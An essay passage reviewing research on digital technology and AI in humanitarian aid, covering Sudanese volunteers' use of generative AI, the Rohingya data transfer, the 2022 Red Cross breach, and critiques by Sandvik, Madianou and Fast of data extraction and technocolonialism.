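Exclusion can also affect the people who deliver aid. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 700 volunteer groups, run kitchens, support clinics and help people displaced by the war that began in April 2023. They took their name from the WhatsApp groups in which volunteers first organised. If OCHA was right that information technology would move power away from headquarters, these groups should be among those gaining it.

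Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed 89 of the volunteers about generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text and other material on request). They then interviewed 15, nine who used the tools in their work and six who did not. Of the survey respondents, 55% used generative AI, 34% did not and 11% were unsure. The most common uses were translation, data analysis and social media posts.

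Some volunteers found AI useful because the war had cut them off from experts. One was checking solar panels at a dialysis centre alone, without a measuring tape and with little hope of returning to the site, so he used Google's Gemini to assess whether shadows would fall on the panels. He then discussed the answer with the engineer. Other volunteers did not use AI to decide what a community needed. One who worked in health said that "AI does not know the actual situation," so she used it to organise material but took her project ideas from volunteers and local people.

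Access was uneven even within the network. Only 45% of respondents said that their internet connection was stable enough, and 39% that their group could afford the costs. Carrying a phone was also dangerous for some people. One non-user, a volunteer who had worked on the front line, hid his phone or left it behind because armed men could search it and treat a message as proof of support for the other side. He recalled that "having a phone was itself a crime". Another non-user expected people in safe places to get steadily better at using AI while those in dangerous places fell behind.

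The tools also did not free volunteers from their dependence on donors, who still decide what to fund. Volunteers used AI to write in English for funders who mostly read English, which should help them compete with international organisations. But when one team wrote a proposal itself and used AI only to arrange it and make tables, the donors told the team they thought a machine had written the whole project. Even limited help from AI can therefore make donors doubt who wrote a proposal, although the study does not establish whether the team lost funding as a result.

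On this evidence, the volunteers have gained capacity, but there is little sign that they have gained power. The evidence is limited because the researchers recruited through existing contacts in the network, a third of survey respondents were coordinators or leaders, and people without a connection were probably under-represented. Interviewees also described their own use of AI, and all but one declined to show it on screen for security reasons. A stronger test would follow groups with and without the tools over several years and compare how much direct funding they received and how freely they could spend it.

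### The Rohingya register and the Red Cross breach

The volunteers had their own ways of protecting the people they helped. One would not give an AI tool a handwritten list of women who had used her services, even to have it typed up. Another asked the tool for a general description of a project and added the names and budgets himself. Ali and colleagues also found that three people who described similar rules seemed to upload names, numbers or original records anyway, though it was unclear whether they had removed identifying details first.

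Large organisations with formal data policies have had much bigger problems, as two cases since 2014 show. The first concerns Rohingya refugees, most of whom fled to Bangladesh to escape the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign of killing and arson. From 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them, recording their names, family details, fingerprints and iris scans. The 2014 article set biometrics aside, but its questions about consent and data sharing apply equally here.

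Human Rights Watch (2021), in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent*, reported that Bangladesh had passed the names of at least 830,000 refugees to Myanmar, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who might return. All but one of the 24 refugees it interviewed said staff had told them to register to receive aid and had not mentioned sharing the data with Myanmar.

UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had explained the purpose of the exercise and separately asked each family for permission to share its data, and that refusing did not affect a family's aid. The two accounts conflict, and 24 interviews are too few to establish what most of the refugees understood. But even on UNHCR's account, people who depended on the agency for food had to decide on the spot whether to let it help send their details to the government they had fled, so it is hard to be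 confident that they consented freely. UNHCR adopted a new general policy on data protection in 2022, but the policy cannot undo earlier transfers of data to another government.

In the second case, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announced in January 2022 that hackers had accessed the records of more than 515,000 people. The people affected included missing people and their families, detainees, and others separated from their relatives by war, migration or disaster. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the data. The hackers had got in on 9 November 2021 through a known software flaw. A fix was available, but the ICRC had not yet installed it. Staff discovered the intrusion 70 days later.

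The ICRC took the servers offline, which interrupted the work of reuniting families, and restored the service with stronger login checks and better detection of intruders. It published an account of its own mistake and began telling the people affected by phone, letter, public announcement and, in some places, in person. It did not name a culprit, and said it had no evidence that anyone had published or traded the data.

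The breach supports the article's warning about combining records. It also gives some support to the "gap studies" that Sandvik and colleagues dismissed, because comparing the ICRC's rules on software updates with its practice might have prevented it. A similar check would not have protected the Rohingya, because officials sent their data to Myanmar. Protecting them would have required collecting less data or keeping registration for aid entirely separate from any plan for return.

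We cannot tell from either case how often such things happen or how much harm follows. The ICRC disclosed its breach, but other organisations may have had breaches that they kept quiet about or never noticed. A refugee or former detainee who comes to harm can seldom prove that a database was the cause. Agencies could start by reporting every serious loss or transfer of personal data to an independent body, which could then stay in touch with the people affected to find out what happens to them.

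## How the agenda was taken up and what its critics say

Many writers since 2014 have asked how technology affects humanitarian aid, and some would have done so without the article. Its influence is easiest to trace in the journal that published it, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which also published it in French as *Technologie humanitaire*. In 2017 the journal published a sequel of sorts, *Do no harm*, by Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald. They count the 2014 article among the foundational work on their subject and repeat its lines of inquiry almost word for word. Their footnote to that passage cites a paper on drones but gives the page numbers of the 2014 article, so the citation is probably a mistake.

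Sandvik co-wrote both pieces, so the borrowing shows that she continued with the agenda but doesn't show that it persuaded anyone else. Devidal, the Red Cross policy adviser, had no part in the article but quotes its central question and cites it repeatedly, which is better evidence of its influence.

### Aid as an experiment

Katja Lindskov Jacobsen had studied the biometric registration of refugees, and Sean Martin McDonald had studied the use of data during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. They and Sandvik argued that much of what agencies call "innovation" is experimentation on people who have not agreed to it. They distinguished between managing risk and introducing it. A surgeon who performs a standard operation in a war zone is managing risks that already exist there, while an agency that tries out unproven software there adds new risks.

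Most industries that affect people this much have to show that a product works before using it widely. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald think emergencies weaken this expectation, because trying anything seems better than doing nothing. They also blame the technology industry's advice to "fail fast", which is easier to follow when failure harms somebody else. In a short version for a blog, *Humanitarian Experimentation* (Jacobsen, Sandvik and McDonald, 2018), they call humanitarian innovation "often human experimentation without accountability".

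Their most useful idea is that technology can do harm by working as designed. When the network failed in Kenyan refugee camps, food distributions that relied on biometric checks were delayed or even cancelled. But the system in the Dadaab camps was also designed to compare refugees' biometric data with that of Kenyan citizens, whom the government had registered for elections. When it worked, it made refugees easier for a state to monitor. Most of the problems in the 2014 article come from failures, such as a payment that doesn't arrive or data that reaches the wrong people. Better engineering might prevent those failures, but it would only make the Dadaab system better at matching records.

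Their second case is the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when aid organisations and researchers pressed for access to phone companies' call records, hoping to trace who had been in contact with the sick. Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, and call records show only roughly where a phone was, so they cannot establish whether two people touched. *Do no harm* treats the wasted effort as a more serious harm than the loss of privacy, because money and attention were scarce. It also infers from telecommunications and data-protection law that organisations probably obtained some records illegally.

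The third case was cargo drones. The start-up Matternet tested them in Lesotho by carrying blood samples from clinics to hospitals. Before a trial in Lilongwe, Malawi, it spent a week preparing the drones to fly safely over densely populated areas. Médecins Sans Frontières lost two of six prototypes when it tried Matternet's drones in Papua New Guinea. A crash can injure people on the ground and destroy a patient's sample. The founder of another company, Zipline, expected success in Rwanda to speed up the adoption of drones in the United States. If so, Africans were taking some of the risk of developing a product for richer markets.

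The three authors use these cases to derive what they call a taxonomy of harms. They separate harm to aid recipients from harm to the organisations, and ask agencies to consider who bears the harm, what else the resources could have paid for, and whether the project exposes the agency to lawsuits or loss of trust. The result is closer to a checklist, because the categories overlap. Its main advance on the 2014 article is to put the burden of proof on the agency. The authors also cover independence, the principle neglected in that article, by asking who stands to gain economically, politically or militarily from a project.

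"Humanitarian technology" uses the word "experimentation" somewhat confusingly. It defines experimentation as a structured process for testing whether something works, but it criticizes agencies for skipping such a process with the call records and the drones. By that definition, aid needed more experiments, such as the trial of phone payments in Niger.

### When the data becomes the purpose

Sandvik later argued in *Humanitarian Extractivism* (2023) that collecting data from people in crises shifts power towards states, companies and aid agencies. The book centres on the "digital body", meaning the records that represent a person in a database, such as fingerprints, legal status and family ties. People increasingly need a digital body to receive aid.

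*Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies* (Fast, 2026) reviews the book alongside two others and describes its main examples. One is PRIMES, UNHCR's system for managing refugees' identities, which can exchange data with government registries and the World Food Programme's platform. Sandvik calls the result the "centralisation of vulnerability". Each connection gives an intruder another way in, and because records can stay in the system indefinitely, people may remain at risk long after the crisis ends. Sandvik's examples include the 2022 Red Cross breach.

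Another example is Khushi Baby, a necklace for infants that contains a digital chip and won attention through a UNICEF competition for wearable devices. According to Sandvik, it grew into "a sophisticated biometric surveillance platform" that gathered data on babies, mothers, families and health workers. She believes the aim shifted from serving mothers and babies to harvesting their data.

This is a stronger claim than any in the 2014 article, which described data collection as a trade-off. A trade-off implies that the agency wants to help people and accepts some danger to their privacy to do so, while "extraction" implies that the data may be what the project is for. The necklace is not quite proof of this, because health workers need records to treat children, and good care can involve collecting a lot of data. Settling the matter would require knowing whether the babies' care improved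 and what anyone else did with the information.

### Madianou and technocolonialism

Mirca Madianou, of Goldsmiths, University of London, reached similar conclusions through fieldwork in the Philippines. After Typhoon Haiyan struck in 2013, agencies made an unusually systematic effort to be accountable to the people they were helping. For *The Appearance of Accountability* (2016), Madianou, Ong and colleagues studied the recovery for a year and interviewed 139 aid workers and affected people. They found that agencies had reduced accountability to collecting feedback, increasingly by mobile phone. The agencies passed this feedback to donors as evidence of "impact" but did not report back to the communities.

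Sandvik and colleagues warned in 2014 that remote tools might lead both aid workers and recipients to overestimate how much influence recipients had. The Philippine study supports the warning and helps explain the problem. Agencies need money from donors, who want evidence of results, and text messages can serve as that evidence whether or not anyone answers them. Madianou later argued that feedback channels can silence the people with the strongest grievances, those whom agencies have left out of a distribution. For instance, an agency that surveys only the families on its list will not hear from a family it wrongly left off.

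*The unaccounted effects of digital transformation*, a case study of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), offers a more hopeful view. It finds that aid recipients used social media to demand accountability outside the official channels, which it describes as democratising. Madianou gives a similar example from the Philippines, where people left off aid lists bombarded community leaders with text messages in protest. Both examples are compatible with her findings about official feedback, because people can put pressure on an agency through a channel it doesn't control. But these demands make an agency accountable only if it has to respond.

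Madianou calls the wider pattern "technocolonialism", a term she introduced in 2019 and developed into a book, *Technocolonialism* (2025). As Fast explains, she argues that digital technology, together with business interests and state power, revives colonial relations between the Global North and South. For example, she compares the iris scans UNHCR introduced to catch refugees who registered twice with colonial officials' fingerprinting of people they suspected of claiming pensions twice. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald had drawn the same connection, tracing the pension checks to Bengal.

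She uses two further ideas to explain how the pattern persists. "Surreptitious experimentation" happens through systems that run in the background of aid without people being asked for consent. Her examples include chatbots, one of which offered automated psychotherapy to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The "humanitarian machine" is her term for standardised, automated aid, which lets agencies make decisions "without appearing to make decisions", for example by using a database to reject a family so that no employee has to refuse them in person.

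Madianou therefore goes further than the 2014 article on both power and harm. Sandvik and colleagues asked researchers to find out where power lay, and Madianou gives a historical account of how it got there, in which race and gender are central. Sandvik and colleagues saw harm as a risk of adopting new tools without enough thought, whereas Madianou believes the system regularly produces harm even when the people running it are thoughtful and well-meaning.

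The colonial parallel is open to challenge, since governments also check for fraud among their own citizens, and using the same technique does not prove they have the same purpose. The parallel is more persuasive as a point about power, because refugees have no vote in how UNHCR is run, while citizens of a democracy who object to a welfare database can vote against the government or go to court.

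In *#Help* (2023), the third book in Fast's review, the legal scholar Fleur Johns is less concerned with blame. She studies digital "interfaces" such as the World Food Programme's live map of hunger, and asks how they change international law and politics. She deliberately avoids judging whether they are good or bad. In one example, fishermen damaged tsunami sensors by mooring their boats to them, and other people stole the equipment to sell as scrap. They were using the technology to feed their families, but this meant losing a warning that might have saved lives.

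### From a research question to Red Cross policy

In *Lost in digital translation?*, Devidal brought the article's question to people who run aid programmes, asking them to test technology against all four humanitarian principles before adopting it. Overall, Devidal complains that technology's opportunities mostly benefit agencies and their partners, while recipients carry most of the risk.

On humanity, Devidal adds the subject of chatbots, which the 2014 article could hardly have covered. Chatbots can seem empathetic, and in a study Devidal cites, health professionals rated a chatbot's answers to medical questions above those of doctors. Devidal argues that the empathy is an illusion and that relying on it could eventually damage trust. The study cannot test this, because the people who rated the answers had not asked the questions. A stronger objection is that chatbots may leave nobody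 responsible for noticing that a person is in danger.

Sandvik et al.'s concern about impartiality was that some people are missing from the data. Devidal points out that an agency must also be able to explain why it helped one group before another, which it can't do if an opaque algorithm made the assessment. Devidal also thinks that people who don't want to be online should still be able to get aid.

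The analysis of independence fills the gap that Sandvik and colleagues left. An agency can become dependent on a supplier because switching would cost too much. Staff may also lose older skills, such as using a VHF radio, that they would need if the internet failed. The choice of supplier can also look political, especially if the company works for an army or an intelligence service. In 2019 the World Food Programme formed a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that serves security agencies. Fears about data can stop food from arriving, whether or not they are justified. Devidal reports an allegation that authorities in one conflict halted the programme's aid over fears about its biometric data.

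Devidal proposes remedies including open-source software, research and development by aid organisations themselves, and digital skills training for all staff. The article carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the ICRC's, but the organisation later adopted a policy on artificial intelligence. Devidal described how the policy was developed in a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog.

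When the ICRC began to survey its use of AI, it found the technology already in use in areas such as logistics and information management. Some staff were experts, while others could not see the basic risks. Under the resulting policy, staff start from a humanitarian problem and consider whether AI can help with it safely. They should use AI only where it makes a tangible difference, and avoid it if it erodes the ICRC's ability to be physically present. This last condition directly addresses the worry about remote management. Devidal also suggests that an organisation that cannot explain when, why and how it uses an AI system should probably not use it.

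The post repeats the distinction between what AI can do "for" humanitarian action and what it can do "to" it, but does not cite the 2014 article. The phrase almost certainly comes from that article, since Devidal had already quoted it. This does not show that the article shaped the policy itself, which also drew on international AI ethics standards, the humanitarian principles and advice from outside experts.

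The post also does not show that the policy works. Devidal calls it "aspirational", and an internal board oversees compliance. A list of AI projects that the board had stopped or changed would be much better evidence. Devidal says that AI governance requires ways for people to complain and obtain a remedy, and alternatives for those who cannot or do not want to use AI. These provisions matter most for accountability because they would give recipients some way to act when a system fails them.

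### Fast's objections

Larissa Fast, a scholar at the University of Manchester who has also worked in humanitarian policy and operations, finds the three books convincing but incomplete. Fast objects that they choose mostly negative cases, and often the same ones. All three discuss the Palantir partnership, a commercial iris-scanning system and the link between the World Food Programme's platform and UNHCR's biometric data. These are large systems run by the richest agencies, and we learn little from them about smaller uses of technology, such as a feedback line that led an agency to change its plans.

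Fast's main counterexample is Ebola. Many health workers in West Africa had no phone credit or stable internet connection. When their reports did not arrive, others took the silence to mean there were no cases, which slowed efforts to contain the disease. By contrast, a text-message system for reporting rumours helped organisations quickly correct false information by text and on community radio.

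*Do no harm* had used the same epidemic as a warning, and both pieces cite the same report, which Fast wrote with Adele Waugaman for the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The two accounts are compatible, because giving a nurse phone credit is a very different use of technology from obtaining a whole population's call records, and the evidence from Ebola favours the first. But anyone who read only one account would get a badly distorted idea of what technology did in the epidemic.

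The objection about bad cases applies to the 2014 article in a milder form. Sandvik and colleagues acknowledged "many positive effects" and reported that electronic payments in Kenya were cheaper and more popular than food aid. They were also responding to what they called an "avalanche" of optimistic scholarship, so it made sense to concentrate on what others had missed. Yet their list of problems with e-transfers combined problems from four separate programmes, which is the sort of selection Fast has in mind.

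A related weakness is that none of the agenda's five lines of inquiry requires researchers to measure benefits. Sandvik and colleagues wanted research to go beyond "the costs and benefits" of surveillance and data collection. Researchers could have followed the agenda faithfully without learning whether phone payments improve children's diets, which economists found out in Niger by asking a question outside the agenda.

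Fast also objects that the books offer few practical steps. Johns says her approach does not yield arguments for reform. Sandvik describes herself as an insider and critical friend of the aid world, which Fast takes as an implied answer. Andrea Düchting of the Centre for Humanitarian Action welcomed Sandvik's book as an "invitation to dialogue". Only Madianou sets out a programme, calling for aid based on social justice, technology designed from the bottom up, and organised solidarity. Fast finds this hopeful but too vague to act on.

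The 2014 article is open to the same criticism, since it called for a regulating framework without saying what that framework should contain. This is more excusable in a research agenda than in a book published nine or eleven years later. Devidal's proposals also show that the critical tradition can produce practical advice, although they come from someone inside an aid organisation.

Fast thinks the lack of practical advice has mattered more since 2025, when the United States cut off funding for USAID and closed it. USAID had paid for much of the data and digital infrastructure that humanitarian agencies rely on, and other donors cut their budgets too. Agencies are unlikely to give up digital tools, but Fast fears they will lose the staff who protect the data.

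### Whether small reforms are enough

Fast also gives the best reply to this demand for practical steps, which is that many of them "only scratch at the surface of harm". An agency could encrypt its feedback system, translate it into more languages and answer every message within a day, and still send the results to donors and make every important decision itself. Madianou thinks agencies are good at inviting critics to speak, adopting some of their suggestions and carrying on much as before.

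This claim is partly true, but it is hard to test because rejecting a reform counts as resistance to change and accepting it counts as evidence that the machine has absorbed the criticism. A better test is whether each reform lets recipients do something that the agency would rather they did not.

Some reforms have transferred real decisions from aid agencies to other people. In Ukraine, people receiving aid have asked agencies to delete their data under the "right to be forgotten", and civil society groups and the government refused to allow biometric registration. These changes are limited and leave the aid system's funding and leadership as they were. They also depended on conditions that many recipients lack. Ukrainians had their government's support, whereas the Rohingya had fled their own government, and UNHCR needed Bangladesh's permission to operate there.

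Deleting data also has drawbacks. Fast notes that historians have relied on old records held by the ICRC and UNHCR, that refugees' descendants might one day want to trace their ancestors' movements, and that records of deaths can help prosecute those responsible. One compromise would be to delete fingerprints and iris scans but keep an archive of other personal details. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because the archive could still leak.

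The funding cuts could lead agencies to automate more or to collect less data. Automation may look like a cheap replacement for staff, but Devidal warns that agencies tend to count the immediate savings and overlook the later costs of experts, training and dependence on a supplier. Collecting less data is a reform that even a poorer agency can afford.
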